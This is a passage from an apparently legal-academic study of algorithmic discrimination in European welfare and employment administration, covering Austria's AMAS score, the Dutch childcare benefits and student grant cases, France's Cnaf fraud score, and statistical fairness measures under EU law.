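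In 2018 the developer, a Viennese research company called Synthesis, published the formula for one version of the short-term calculation. The formula starts at 0.10 and adds or subtracts a weight for each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Weight | Reference group | Article 9 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | −0.14 | Male | No |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | Under 30 | No |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | Under 30 | No |
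| Citizen of another EU state | +0.16 | Austrian | No |
| Citizen of a non-EU state | −0.05 | Austrian | No |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | No impairment | Yes |
| Care duties, women only | −0.15 | No care duties | No |

Other weights covered education, region, occupation and work history, and some of these were larger. The model turns the sum *s* into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A young Austrian man with reference values for everything else has a sum of 0.10 and a 52 per cent chance. A woman over 50 with a health impairment and otherwise the same data has a sum of −1.41 and a 20 per cent chance.

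A small weight can move a person into a different group when their score is near a threshold. A man whose sum is 0.75 has a 68 per cent chance and is in the high group. A woman with otherwise identical data has a sum of 0.61 and a 65 per cent chance, which puts her in the middle group. If she also has care duties, her chance drops to 61 per cent. A father with the same duties stays at 68 per cent, because the developers had found no negative effect of care duties on men's prospects and the model did not count them for men.

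In this example, the deduction entitles the woman to more help than the man. At the lower threshold, a similar deduction would have the opposite effect and could exclude her from an expensive training course. That threshold depended on the long-term calculation, which had its own weights, so the published weights don't show how many women or older people would have lost help.

### The defence that the model only describes the labour market

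The service and its supporters argued that the model measured existing disadvantages and did not discriminate. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco quote the social affairs ministry's position that the model should reflect people's opportunities "as realistically as possible" so that the service could use its resources efficiently.

This argument has some merit. If employers are less likely to hire women over 50, a model that ignores sex and age will overestimate these women's chances. It would place some of them in the high group, where they would be left to search on their own. A service that wants to help people who face discrimination needs to know who they are. The service also aimed to spend a larger share of its budget on women than their share of the unemployed.

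The argument is much weaker for the decision that follows the prediction. Employers' past choices are part of the data, and Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that a system trained on biased human decisions reproduces the bias. Once the service withholds expensive training from people with low predicted chances, employers' prejudice affects how the state distributes training. The allocation may be unlawful even if the prediction is accurate, just as accurate actuarial tables did not justify charging women and men different insurance premiums in *Test-Achats*.

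The sex weight is the hardest to defend legally, because Directive 2006/54 covers vocational guidance and training and allows no general justification for direct discrimination. Counting care duties only for women is just as hard to defend, because a mother and a father with the same duties get different scores. Where the deduction gives a woman more support, the service could try to present it as positive action, which EU law permits within limits, but nobody designed the formula for that purpose. The service could not make that argument at the lower threshold.

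Age is easier to justify because Article 6 of Directive 2000/78 lets national law distinguish by age for reasons of employment policy if the means are appropriate and necessary. The service would still have to show that expensive training does less for people over 50. The model only predicted whether they would find work, and someone with poor prospects may gain a great deal from a course. A health impairment that amounts to a disability raises the same problem, and the directive also requires reasonable accommodation in employment and training.

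The citizenship weight gave citizens of other EU states better scores than Austrians, which could move them into the high group and so give them less support. That is arguably incompatible with their right to the same assistance as Austrians, even though the weight is positive.

### The litigation over the Austrian score

No court decided any of these equality questions. The litigation was about data protection and began after protests by civil rights organisations. *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit* (Allhutter and Mager, 2021) mentions these protests. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the use of AMAS from January 2021 unless the employment service had a suitable legal basis by then. It argued that a law must expressly provide for profiling because profiling creates new information about a person. The statute described the service's tasks only in general terms.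 The authority also considered the score an automated decision under Article 22, since the rules that gave advisers the final decision were internal and did not bind the service.

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020. It regarded the score as one source of information for an adviser and saw no relevant difference between a person and a computer assessing the same data.

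On 21 December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside. It had waited for *SCHUFA*, which was decided two weeks earlier. The court rejected a large part of the authority's case. It held that Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR did not require a law that mentioned profiling, because Article 22 deals with the specific dangers of profiling. The service could process health data under Article 9(2)(g), since helping people into work is a substantial public interest and AMAS used only impairments that limited the work a person could do. Confidentiality rules and limits on disclosure provided the necessary protection. The stricter Austrian rule on interference by state authorities did not apply. As Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco explain, the court classified support for jobseekers as a private-law activity because the service had no coercive powers there.

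The authority succeeded on Article 22. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the score is a decision if it largely determines the jobseeker's group, even when an adviser has the final say. The score could still be decisive even if guidelines and training showed that advisers did not follow the model blindly. If it was, the service needed a law under Article 22(2)(b), and the employment service statute evidently contained no such provision.

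The Verwaltungsgerichtshof could not settle whether the AMAS score was decisive, because the lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them. It sent the case back for those findings and for an examination of whether any other legal basis existed. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco overstate the judgment when they write that the court found AMAS to be a solely automated decision.

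On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service. According to PPC Land, it found that advisers always spoke to the jobseeker before assessing her chances and had to correct the score where it was wrong. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Advisers could see an explanation of each classification and ask a specialist in their office to check it. The service also monitored how often advisers made changes, so it could step in if someone accepted every score. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation, but the court saw no sign that these advisers would do so against clear instructions.

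That conclusion rests more on how the service had organised the system than on how advisers would have behaved under pressure, because AMAS never became compulsory nationwide. Polish counsellors could also change a jobseeker's profile but almost never did. Austrian advisers had better information and more explicit duties, which may have made a difference, but a national rollout would have tested this much better.

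The Federal Administrative Court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although an extraordinary one remained possible, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The service won its case too late to save the project. VOL.AT reports that the service had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out reviving the system. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) repeated the legal test in June 2026 in a case about credit scores.

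If the score had been decisive, the health variable would have brought it under Article 22(4). A parliament could have met that paragraph's requirements by passing a suitable law, and the paragraph would not have covered the deductions for women and older people. The 2025 judgment found that Article 22 did not apply, so Article 22(4) did not cover even the health variable. A jobseeker who objected to her score would have had to rely on equality law or on the fairness principle that the Dutch data protection authority used in the childcare benefits case.

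### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Dutch parents who work can receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax administration's benefits office pays it in advance based on estimates and settles the amount later. From 2013 the office used a risk classification model to choose applications for closer checking. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, scored new ones on many indicators, and sent those with the highest scores to an official.

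One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Nationality was relevant to eligibility, since people without Dutch nationality qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the office could have checked their residence status directly. Using nationality as a risk indicator could raise the score of a Spanish nurse or a lawfully resident Turkish father merely for not being Dutch.

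Officials also used nationality outside the model, when they searched for organised fraud. In one case, a suspicion about some 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led them to look up all of the roughly 6,000 Ghanaian applicants. The tax administration should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationality in January 2014, but in May 2018 its systems still held them for about 1.4 million people.

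For years, when a check found even a small error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, the office demanded the whole allowance back. Many families suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused a normal repayment plan to parents they suspected of intent or gross negligence. Parents lost their homes and jobs, and some marriages broke up. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each of them at least €30,000.

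The nationality indicator did not cause all of this. The harsh repayment rule came from the office's reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. The office also stopped many allowances after investigating whole childcare agencies, rather than because of an individual score. The model affected who was checked and therefore who was exposed to the repayment rule. Nobody has established how many families would have escaped harm if the model had ignored nationality.

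The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its investigation in July 2020 and in December 2021 announced a €2.75 million fine against the finance minister, as the controller. It found three breaches: keeping the second nationalities, using nationality in the risk model, and using it in the search for organised fraud. None of this was necessary for the office's task, so the processing had no legal basis. The authority also found that using nationality in the model and the fraud searches was discriminatory and therefore unfair.

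The authority based these findings on the requirement of lawful and fair processing in Articles 5 and 6 of the GDPR and, for the years before May 2018, in the earlier Dutch data protection act. Because it did not need Article 22, it did not have to argue about whether the officials who received the high-scoring applications played a meaningful part, which might have taken years, as it did in Austria. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that many discrimination risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions, and the fairness principle applies to both. It also did not matter that Article 9 does not list nationality.

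A regulator's decision carries less weight than a judgment of the Court of Justice, which has not yet ruled on whether discriminatory processing always breaches the fairness principle. The Dutch authority's reasoning is still persuasive, because it is hard to call processing fair when it violates a fundamental right. The same reasoning would apply to the Austrian sex weight. Unlike Article 22, however, the fairness principle does not specify how to prevent discrimination, and the Dutch authority applied it only after the harm was done. The tax administration had already removed the nationality indicator from the model in October 2018, about five years after the model came into use.

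## When neutral criteria put a group at a disadvantage

Removing nationality from the childcare model ended one breach of the law, but applicants of foreign origin could still be checked more often than others. A model can disadvantage people who share a protected characteristic even if it never receives that characteristic as an input. Other variables may act as proxies for it, the training data may record earlier officials' decisions, or the model may predict something other than what the authority wants to know.

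### Why deleting the sensitive column is not enough

Suppose a city has 2,000 benefit claimants, 1,000 in a northern district and 1,000 in a southern one. In the north, 700 claimants belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 100 in the south. In the past, officials in both districts marked 20 per cent of minority claimants' files as suspicious and 10 per cent of everyone else's.

A model trained on these files with a column for ethnic origin gives minority claimants a score of 20 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. If the developers delete that column but keep the district, the model gives each claimant the average for their district, which is 17 per cent in the north and 11 per cent in the south. An office that checks the higher-scoring half of its claimants then checks everyone in the north, including 88 per cent of the minority claimants but only 25 per cent of the others.

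The district is a proxy here, connected with suspicion only through its link to ethnic origin. Deleting the ethnic column spared the 100 minority claimants in the south, but it exposed 300 northerners from the majority to the same checks as their neighbours, much like the grocer in *CHEZ*. The developers could delete the district as well, but the model might then pick up the same information from the rent or the children's school. Legally, deleting the ethnic column mainly changes the type of case. Using ethnic origin was direct discrimination, which the city could not justify, while using the district is normally indirect discrimination, which it may be able to justify, unless it chose the district because of who lives there.

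Another fault in the example is that nobody established whether the officials' suspicions were right. The Dutch childcare model had this weakness because it learned from officials' earlier verdicts. Records of proven errors can also mislead if one group was checked more than another. If two groups of 1,000 people each have an error rate of 5 per cent, and the office checks 400 people in the first group and 100 in the second, it will find about 20 errors in the first and five in the second. A model that treats unchecked files as correct will rate the first group as four times as risky.

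A poorly chosen target can cause the same harm even if the records are accurate. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an American program that selected patients for extra medical care by predicting their future costs. The program did not use race, and its cost predictions were reasonably accurate. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers calculated that correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

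### What the French family benefits score predicts

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) runs France's family benefits system, which also pays housing aid, disability benefits and the minimum income. Every month it calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each claimant's file, and its local offices use the scores to choose which claimants to check. In October 2024 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations challenged the scoring system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings*, the scoring uses data on 32.3 million people, 13.5 million of them children.

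Cnaf trains its model on an annual survey in which inspectors examine 10,500 randomly chosen files. For the version developed in 2018, it analysed 4,360 variables and kept 41 that helped identify overpayments of more than €600 lasting over six months. The random selection is a strength because the data do not depend on whom the offices suspected in earlier years. But the score predicts overpayments whatever their cause, and the claimants say that most come from unintentional mistakes in people's declarations.

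Cnaf long refused to disclose the code of the version in use. In January 2026 it switched to a new version and published the code. La Quadrature du Net welcomed this step but called it insufficient in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The new version combines two models, one for months when the system filled in the claimant's income automatically and one for months when it did not. Each characteristic has an odds ratio, which raises the score if it is above 1 and lowers it if it is below 1. The table gives some of the ratios from La Quadrature du Net's brief to the court, *Mémoire en observations* (2026).

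| Characteristic of the household | Income not pre-filled | Income pre-filled |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's partner does not work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Child maintenance could be declared | 1.9 | Not listed |
| Benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in minimum income entitlement within two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
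| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The ratios multiply. Suppose a household starts with a 5 per cent risk, or odds of about 0.053 (0.05/0.95). If it receives more than €250 a month in in-work benefit, the first model multiplies the odds by 2.7, which raises the risk to 12 per cent. Total benefits of between €200 and €1,400 then raise it to 18 per cent, and the possibility of child maintenance raises it to 29 per cent. A household that also starts at 5 per cent but earns twice the minimum wage drops to under 3 per cent.

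The brief does not list sex or single parenthood among the variables that raise the score. But child maintenance concerns parents who live apart, and women head most single-parent families, so a working single mother can easily reach the 29 per cent in this example. The maintenance variable is a proxy even if Cnaf included it only because maintenance complicates calculating benefits.

### Who is selected

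In 2021 the local offices carried out 254,158 checks because of high scores, or about 1.9 for every 100 of the 13.66 million claimant households. In a note on a November 2025 meeting of its ethics group, Cnaf (2025) reported that single-parent families accounted for 27 per cent of the large, long-lasting overpayments but 49 per cent of the top 1 per cent of scores under the 2018 model. Inspectors check nearly every file in that top 1 per cent.

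An internal Cnaf study from October 2025 compared claimants in the top 5 per cent of scores with all claimants, for both the 2018 model and its successor. Single parents, especially single mothers, were over-represented in the top 5 per cent, as were households with children, unemployed people, low earners, couples with at least one foreign partner and people from outside the EU. Cnaf told the court that the study was not reliable or significant, which is unconvincing because it covered every claimant in 2024 rather than a sample. The top 5 per cent is a wider group than the people checked, but for the 2018 model the study also reported the checks launched in 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* notes that most groups made up about the same share of those checks as of the top 5 per cent.

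### The claim before the Conseil d'État

The claimants argue that the score is itself a solely automated decision, as in *SCHUFA*. Cnaf replies that an inspector decides whether to open a check, that inspectors do not see the scores, and that only a formal administrative act can be a decision. According to its figures, the share of people checked within a year of being scored rises from 28 per cent for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63 per cent for scores above 0.9, so more than a third of the people with the highest scores are not checked within that year.

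Cnaf's argument about administrative acts is weak because "decision" in Article 22 is an EU law concept that does not depend on French categories. Its figures are a better defence, since 63 per cent is well below the "almost all cases" of *SCHUFA*. But they combine different kinds of checks and local offices with different thresholds, and inspectors receive the files sorted by score. For the highest-scoring 1 per cent, where nearly everyone is checked, the score looks decisive even if no inspector sees it.

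Cnaf also says that a check only requires people to answer an inspector's questions. The claimants describe inspectors who visit homes, question neighbours and count toothbrushes, which would be a significant effect on almost any reading. If Article 22 applies, Cnaf needs a law that authorises the decision, and the general permission in French law excludes sensitive data. The 2014 version of the score took into account whether someone received the disabled adults' allowance, which reveals information about their health.

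The equality claim relies more on French law than on EU law. The claimants cite the Race Equality Directive, which does not cover nationality, and Directive 79/7 on sex equality in social security, which does not cover family benefits. In *Jackson and Cresswell* (1992), the Court of Justice held that Directive 79/7 does not cover general income support either. A French statute of 2008 is much broader, because its protected grounds include family situation and vulnerability caused by a person's economic situation.

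The claimants allege both direct and indirect discrimination under that statute. They consider it direct discrimination that a non-working partner or a benefit payment raises the score. Cnaf answers that it cannot calculate anyone's entitlement without these data. The claimants are right that this answer is not sufficient, since data that an agency needs to pay a benefit are not automatically acceptable for choosing whom to suspect, as the Dutch authority found with nationality. Still, the allegation of direct discrimination goes rather far. People who receive in-work benefit usually have a low income, but receiving it is not the same as being economically vulnerable, so most of these variables fit better under indirect discrimination.

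Ten more organisations joined the case in November 2025. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice. According to Solidaires (2026), a trade union federation that supports the claim, the written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the coalition expected a hearing that spring.

### Aim, suitability and necessity in the French case

Fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, and Cnaf (2026) reported €508.8 million of detected fraud for 2025, up from €449.2 million for 2024. The claimants object that the score targets overpayments rather than fraud, and that recovering overpayments is a lesser aim. But paying people the right amount is also a legitimate aim for a benefits agency, and France's independent rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, accepted both the fight against fraud and the sound management of public money as legitimate.

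Cnaf's choice of aim matters more when assessing whether the score is an appropriate means. If the aim is to fight fraud, the model is poorly suited to it because it cannot distinguish deliberate false statements from mistakes. If the aim is correct payment, the model should also detect underpayments, which are just as incorrect. Cnaf says that checks can reveal underpayments, but it trained the 2018 model to find only overpayments. EU law requires a measure to pursue its aim consistently, and a court could reasonably ask why Cnaf targets only the errors that cost the state money.

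The score must also be effective at identifying files with errors. Cnaf can show whether it is by comparing the error rate among high scorers with the rate inspectors find in the randomly chosen files of its annual survey. The claimants say that Cnaf's own statistics show the score is less effective than other kinds of checks. Even if the model as a whole performs well, a court may examine individual variables. Earlier versions used the number of days a benefit claimant had logged in to the website and the number of emails on file. These variables may correlate with overpayments in one year's survey, but it is hard to explain why they should do so in the next.

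Cnaf has the most to prove on necessity. The claimants propose random checks, or targeting based on fraud schemes that human investigators have identified. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale would have required random selection unless information pointed to fraud in the particular case, with no regard to family situation, income or benefits received. Cnaf's ethics group expected a debate about random checks to be hard to avoid because these models have become such a sensitive subject in Europe.

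Cnaf answered in court that its targeting tends "by construction" to affect poorer households more than well-off ones, though it affects households with no income less, and that random selection would put a different pressure on certain groups. This is true but a weak defence, because a random draw would give every household the same chance of a visit. The "different pressure" would therefore fall partly on people who are now unlikely to be visited. A stronger argument would be that random checks would find far fewer errors.

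Automatically pre-filling income is milder than either alternative, at least for mistakes in declarations. If the state already has a claimant's wage data, it can prevent these mistakes instead of sending an inspector to look for them. France has started doing this, and each improvement should reduce the number of errors that can be found only with a score. Pre-filling will not help with undeclared partners or work paid in cash, so some checks will still be necessary.

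In October 2025 the ombudsman concluded that Cnaf had not provided enough information to establish that checking protected groups more often was appropriate and necessary. She found that evidence about the alternatives was missing, but she did not rule out that the practice could be justified. Her opinion does not bind the Conseil d'État.

### The Dutch student grant checks

The Dutch education agency, the Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), used a much simpler system. Students who live away from their parents receive a higher grant, which gives some students who live at home a reason to register elsewhere. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile with three criteria to help choose whom to check. Scores were higher for students in vocational education than for those at universities, for younger students, and for those registered close to their parents. Staff then selected students from the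 results, and inspectors could visit the address. If they judged that a student did not live there, the student had to repay money and usually received a fine.

None of the three criteria mentions origin. In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that about 97 per cent of the students in nearly 400 cases handled by lawyers had a migration background. That figure cannot measure the profile's bias, because students who hire a lawyer are not a representative sample of those checked. The minister still considered it serious enough to suspend the profile, and DUO selected students at random during the investigations.

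The non-profit organisation Algorithm Audit later obtained aggregate figures from the national statistics office on the origins of more than 250,000 students. The figures confirmed that the profile had given students with a non-European migration background high risk scores more often than students of Dutch origin, and that DUO had selected them for checks more often. These figures are much better evidence than the lawyers' cases because they include students who were never checked.

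Several moderate correlations can combine into a large disparity. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the students with a migration background are in vocational education, compared with a quarter of other students. Suppose also that 60 per cent of students with a migration background live near their parents, compared with 30 per cent of the others. If the two characteristics are independent within each group, 30 per cent of the first group meet both criteria, compared with 7.5 per cent of the second. Students with a migration background are then twice as likely to meet each criterion but four times as likely to meet both, so it isn't enough to test the criteria one by one.

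DUO's aim was legitimate, because a grant for living away from home should go to students who actually live away. Distance is also a plausible criterion, because a student registered two streets from her parents has less need to move out than one who studies 150 kilometres away, and can more easily return home at night. But housing shortages and family ties also keep students in the same city as their parents, and those who grew up in a large city can often study there.

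The type of education is much harder to defend as a criterion, since a future electrician has no obvious reason to lie about her address more often than a future lawyer. DUO would have needed solid data to show such a difference, and data from its own earlier checks would not have been enough, because the profile had influenced who was checked. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had no proper basis for the distinctions and that the checks were discriminatory and unlawful. According to the authority, DUO had selected about 21,500 students for checks between 2013 and 2022 partly by using the profile.

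DUO's necessity argument is weaker than Cnaf's. A random draw was clearly workable, because DUO switched to one as soon as the minister suspended the profile. A random draw would probably have found fewer false addresses per visit, but DUO could not say how many fewer without a reliable comparison. DUO could also have removed one source of the disparity by dropping the type of education and keeping distance, the most relevant criterion.

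In March 2024, after an investigation by the consultancy PwC, the education minister acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised without waiting for a court ruling. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students. The students did not have to prove that they had lived at their registered address, so some of the money will presumably go to people who had broken the rules.

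A German court might well have refused such students. *Case 6* (Zußner, 2026) compares how several legal systems would treat an invented fraud detector that selects foreigners more often. The German contributors argue that a claimant who was not entitled to a benefit must repay it even if the selection was discriminatory, because nobody can demand to benefit from an illegality that others got away with. Under the Austrian answer, a court could annul the repayment order for discrimination where necessary. The German argument concerns what happens after an error comes to light. It does not make the selection lawful or address the complaint of a student whom inspectors visited for no good reason.

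### How far accuracy justifies a criterion

The best argument for a predictive criterion is that it reduces the number of people inspected who have done nothing wrong. Suppose inspectors find an error in half of the high-scoring files they check, but in only one in ten files chosen at random. To find 50,000 errors, they must visit 100,000 households with the score and 500,000 without it. The score therefore spares 400,000 households whose files contain no error. If single parents make up 49 per cent of visits with the score and 20 per cent with random selection, the score increases their share of visits, but inspectors still visit fewer of them, 49,000 instead of 100,000.

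This argument works only if the agency uses the score to make fewer visits. In practice, the number of inspectors usually determines the number of visits, and the claimants say French inspectors have targets for how many high-scoring files they check. If inspectors make 100,000 visits either way, they go to 49,000 single-parent homes under the score and 20,000 under the draw. The state recovers more money with the score, but single parents bear much of the burden of inspection.

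Selecting people by accurate risk estimates can also turn a small difference between groups into a large difference in treatment. Imagine 100,000 households, of which 20,000 are single-parent families with a 12 per cent risk of overpayment, while the others have an 8 per cent risk. Single-parent families then account for 2,400 of the 8,800 overpayments, or 27 per cent. If the model has no other information about the households and the agency checks the 20,000 with the highest estimated risk, it will check all the single-parent families and nobody else. It will find 2,400 overpayments, compared with about 1,760 from a random draw. Although the model's risk estimates are exactly right, 17,600 single-parent families with correct payments will be checked.

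A real model has more variables, so the result is less extreme, but the same mechanism may explain part of the gap between 27 and 49 per cent in Cnaf's figures. It also shows why a group's share of offenders is a poor justification for its share of the checks. *Test-Achats* suggests that a person who differs from the group average can still object to being judged by it, even when the average is reliable.

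The legal test compares the benefit of the extra accuracy with the burden on the group. In the example, the agency could choose half of its 20,000 households by score and half by lottery. It would find roughly 2,080 overpayments, and the single-parent share of the checks would fall from 100 to about 60 per cent. To keep the original selection, the agency would have to show that finding 320 more overpayments justifies the extra burden on single parents. This would be easier if the overpayments were large frauds rather than small mistakes, and harder if each check involved a home visit rather than a request for a payslip.

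## How unequal outcomes are measured and corrected

A court can weigh extra accuracy against the burden on a group only if somebody has measured both. Measurement usually starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the resource or whom the authority picks for a check.

In a hypothetical city, 1,000 people apply for 200 homes and are ranked by a computed score. Group A, the ethnic majority, has 700 applicants and gets 160 homes, while Group B, a minority, has 300 and gets 40.

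### Selection rates

Dividing homes by applicants gives a selection rate of 160/700 = 22.9 per cent for A and 40/300 = 13.3 per cent for B. The difference is 9.5 percentage points. The ratio is 13.3/22.9 = 0.58, so an applicant from B is a little over half as likely to get a home as one from A.

The difference and the ratio can give quite different impressions. The city refuses 77.1 per cent of A's applicants and 86.7 per cent of B's. The difference is still 9.5 points, but the ratio of the refusal rates is 0.89, which makes the gap seem much smaller. Since 1978, US federal agencies have used a rule of thumb in employment cases that a ratio of success rates below four fifths suggests discrimination. The city would fail that test, but EU law has no such rule.

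If both groups had the same selection rate, which computer scientists call demographic parity, 20 per cent of applicants in each group would get a home. Group A would get 140 homes and group B would get 60, which is 20 more than B gets now. Whether B's applicants have a legal claim to those 20 homes depends on why the current rates differ.

### Comparing applicants with the same need

Suppose the homes are meant mainly for people in need, and the city divides its applicants into two bands.

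| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High need | 100 of 200 housed (50%) | 25 of 50 housed (50%) |
| Lower need | 60 of 500 housed (12%) | 15 of 250 housed (6%) |
| All applicants | 160 of 700 housed (22.9%) | 40 of 300 housed (13.3%) |

Applicants from both groups are equally likely to get a home in the high-need band, but in the lower band B's applicants are half as likely as A's. If the 75 homes in the lower band went to both groups at the same rate of 10 per cent, A would get 50 and B 25, so ten homes would move from A to B. The overall rates would then be 21.4 per cent for A and 16.7 per cent for B. The remaining gap of 4.8 points, half the original, exists because 29 per cent of A's applicants are in high need but only 17 per cent of B's.

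The original totals could also arise without any inequality within the bands. If the city gave all 200 homes to high-need applicants and housed 80 per cent of them in each group, A would get 160 homes and B 40, as before. So the city can't tell from the overall rates alone whether its lower-need applicants from B have a grievance.

A gap that remains among people with the same relevant characteristics is called conditional demographic disparity. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose it as the standard statistical evidence for cases about algorithms. Their version compares the make-up of the winners and losers within each band:

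- share of the successful = successful people from the protected group / all successful people
- share of the unsuccessful = unsuccessful people from the protected group / all unsuccessful people

There is a disparity if B makes up a larger share of the refused than of the housed. In the high-need band, B makes up 20 per cent of both groups. In the lower band, B makes up 20 per cent of the housed but 34.8 per cent of the refused.

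The citywide summary averages the figures for each band, weighted by the number of applicants. In this average, group B makes up 20 per cent of those housed and 31.1 per cent of those refused, compared with 20 and 32.5 per cent before the split into bands. Need therefore explains very little of the gap between these two shares, although it explains half of the gap in selection rates. Few people in the lower band get a home, so the inequality there looks small in percentage points but large in the make-up of those housed. Readers can check both measures if the city publishes the counts in each band.

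The classic example of such a split is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but no department was significantly biased against women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. In a published subset of six departments, women made up 32 per cent of those admitted and 46 per cent of those rejected. After Wachter and colleagues adjusted for department, women made up 42 per cent of those admitted and 40 per cent of those rejected.

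Someone must decide which characteristics are relevant when comparing applicants, and that choice can hide discrimination. Need is a natural choice for social housing. But if the city compared applicants only within the same district, part of the gap might disappear because the score penalises districts where group B's members live, and that penalty may be what they are complaining about.

The data on need may also be wrong. Suppose 50 of B's lower-band applicants are in high need but could not get the medical certificate that the city requires. B then has 100 high-need applicants, and the city housed at most 40 of them, even if all 15 of the lower-band homes went to people without the certificate. The table would show equal rates of 50 per cent only because the city had put these 50 applicants in the wrong band.

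### Why EU law has no numerical threshold

The Court of Justice came closest to describing a method in *Seymour-Smith* (1999). British workers could complain of unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a condition that 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met. The Court said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men and women who could and could not meet the condition. It said the figures did not appear, on their face, to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller disparity could count if it persisted over a long period. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found the disparity considerable but held that the rule was justified.

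The difference there was 8.5 points, close to the 9.5 points in the invented city, but the ratio was 0.89 rather than 0.58. The applicants' lawyer would naturally cite the ratio, and the city's lawyer would cite the difference.

In other cases, the Court has looked only at who was disadvantaged. It found indirect discrimination where women were 80 per cent of the affected group, and in another case accepted 87 per cent as enough to indicate it. An advocate general advising the Court thought 60 per cent would probably not be enough. Wachter and colleagues call the test behind such cases "negative dominance", which requires the protected group to be more than half of the losers and less than half of the winners.

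The test works reasonably well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. In the example, B makes up 32.5 per cent of the refused applicants, so the test detects no disparity. Even if the city gave B no homes, B would make up only 300 of the 800 people refused, or 37.5 per cent. Wachter et al. are right that courts should drop this test for minorities.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, argues against a fixed threshold for unlawful disparity. EU judges consider how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it continues an old injustice, and the paper treats this flexibility as intentional and desirable. It warns that developers may choose a convenient number and build it into the software, which would in effect move a decision from judges to engineers. It therefore proposes conditional demographic disparity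 as an early warning and as common evidence for both sides of a case, without a pass mark.

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the lack of a black-and-white rule among the weaknesses of the ban on indirect discrimination. This makes it hard for a designer to know in advance whether a system is lawful. A public body can reduce the problem by setting its own threshold at which it must investigate a gap in outcomes, as long as it doesn't treat every smaller gap as lawful.

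Statistical significance is a poor substitute for a threshold. If the city had drawn lots among its lower-need applicants, a gap as large as the one between 12 and 6 per cent would have arisen about one time in a hundred, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But in a national benefits system with millions of claimants, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. Wachter and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the gap, which matters more to the people affected.

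### Error rates and calibration

Other measures compare how often the system is wrong between groups. They require a reliable record of the truth, which is often missing. In the example, we assume the score was meant to identify high need, and we count an offer of a home as a positive prediction.

- False negative rate = high-need applicants refused / all high-need applicants. It is 50 per cent in both groups.
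- False positive rate = lower-need applicants housed / all lower-need applicants. It is 12 per cent in A and 6 per cent in B.
- Precision = high-need applicants housed / all applicants housed. It is 100/160 = 62.5 per cent in A and 25/40 = 62.5 per cent in B.

A false positive benefits the applicant in housing allocation, but in fraud detection it subjects someone who has done nothing wrong to an inspection.

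A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of high need in every group. Among applicants whom the model gives a 30 per cent chance of being in high need, about 30 per cent should be in high need, whether they belong to A or B. As a formula, P(high need | score = s, group A) = P(high need | score = s, group B) = s. Precision is a similar measure, but it covers only people above the cut-off. Below the cut-off, 100 of A's 540 refused applicants are in high need (18.5 per cent), compared with 25 of B's 260 (9.6 per cent), so a refused applicant from A is about twice as likely to be in high need as one from B.

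The measures conflict because the groups differ in need. If p is the share of a group that is in high need, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate).

The false positive rate is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12 per cent for A and 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6 per cent for B. The rates differ because the first factor differs between the groups, while the other two are the same. Moving ten homes from A to B would make the false positive rates equal, but precision would then be 67 per cent in A and 50 per cent in B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves this conflict between equal false positive rates and equal precision, and applies it to COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending.

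*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that if an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a calibrated score cannot have the same average in both groups. Unless the score predicts perfectly, it also cannot have equal averages across the groups both for people who have the outcome and for people who don't.

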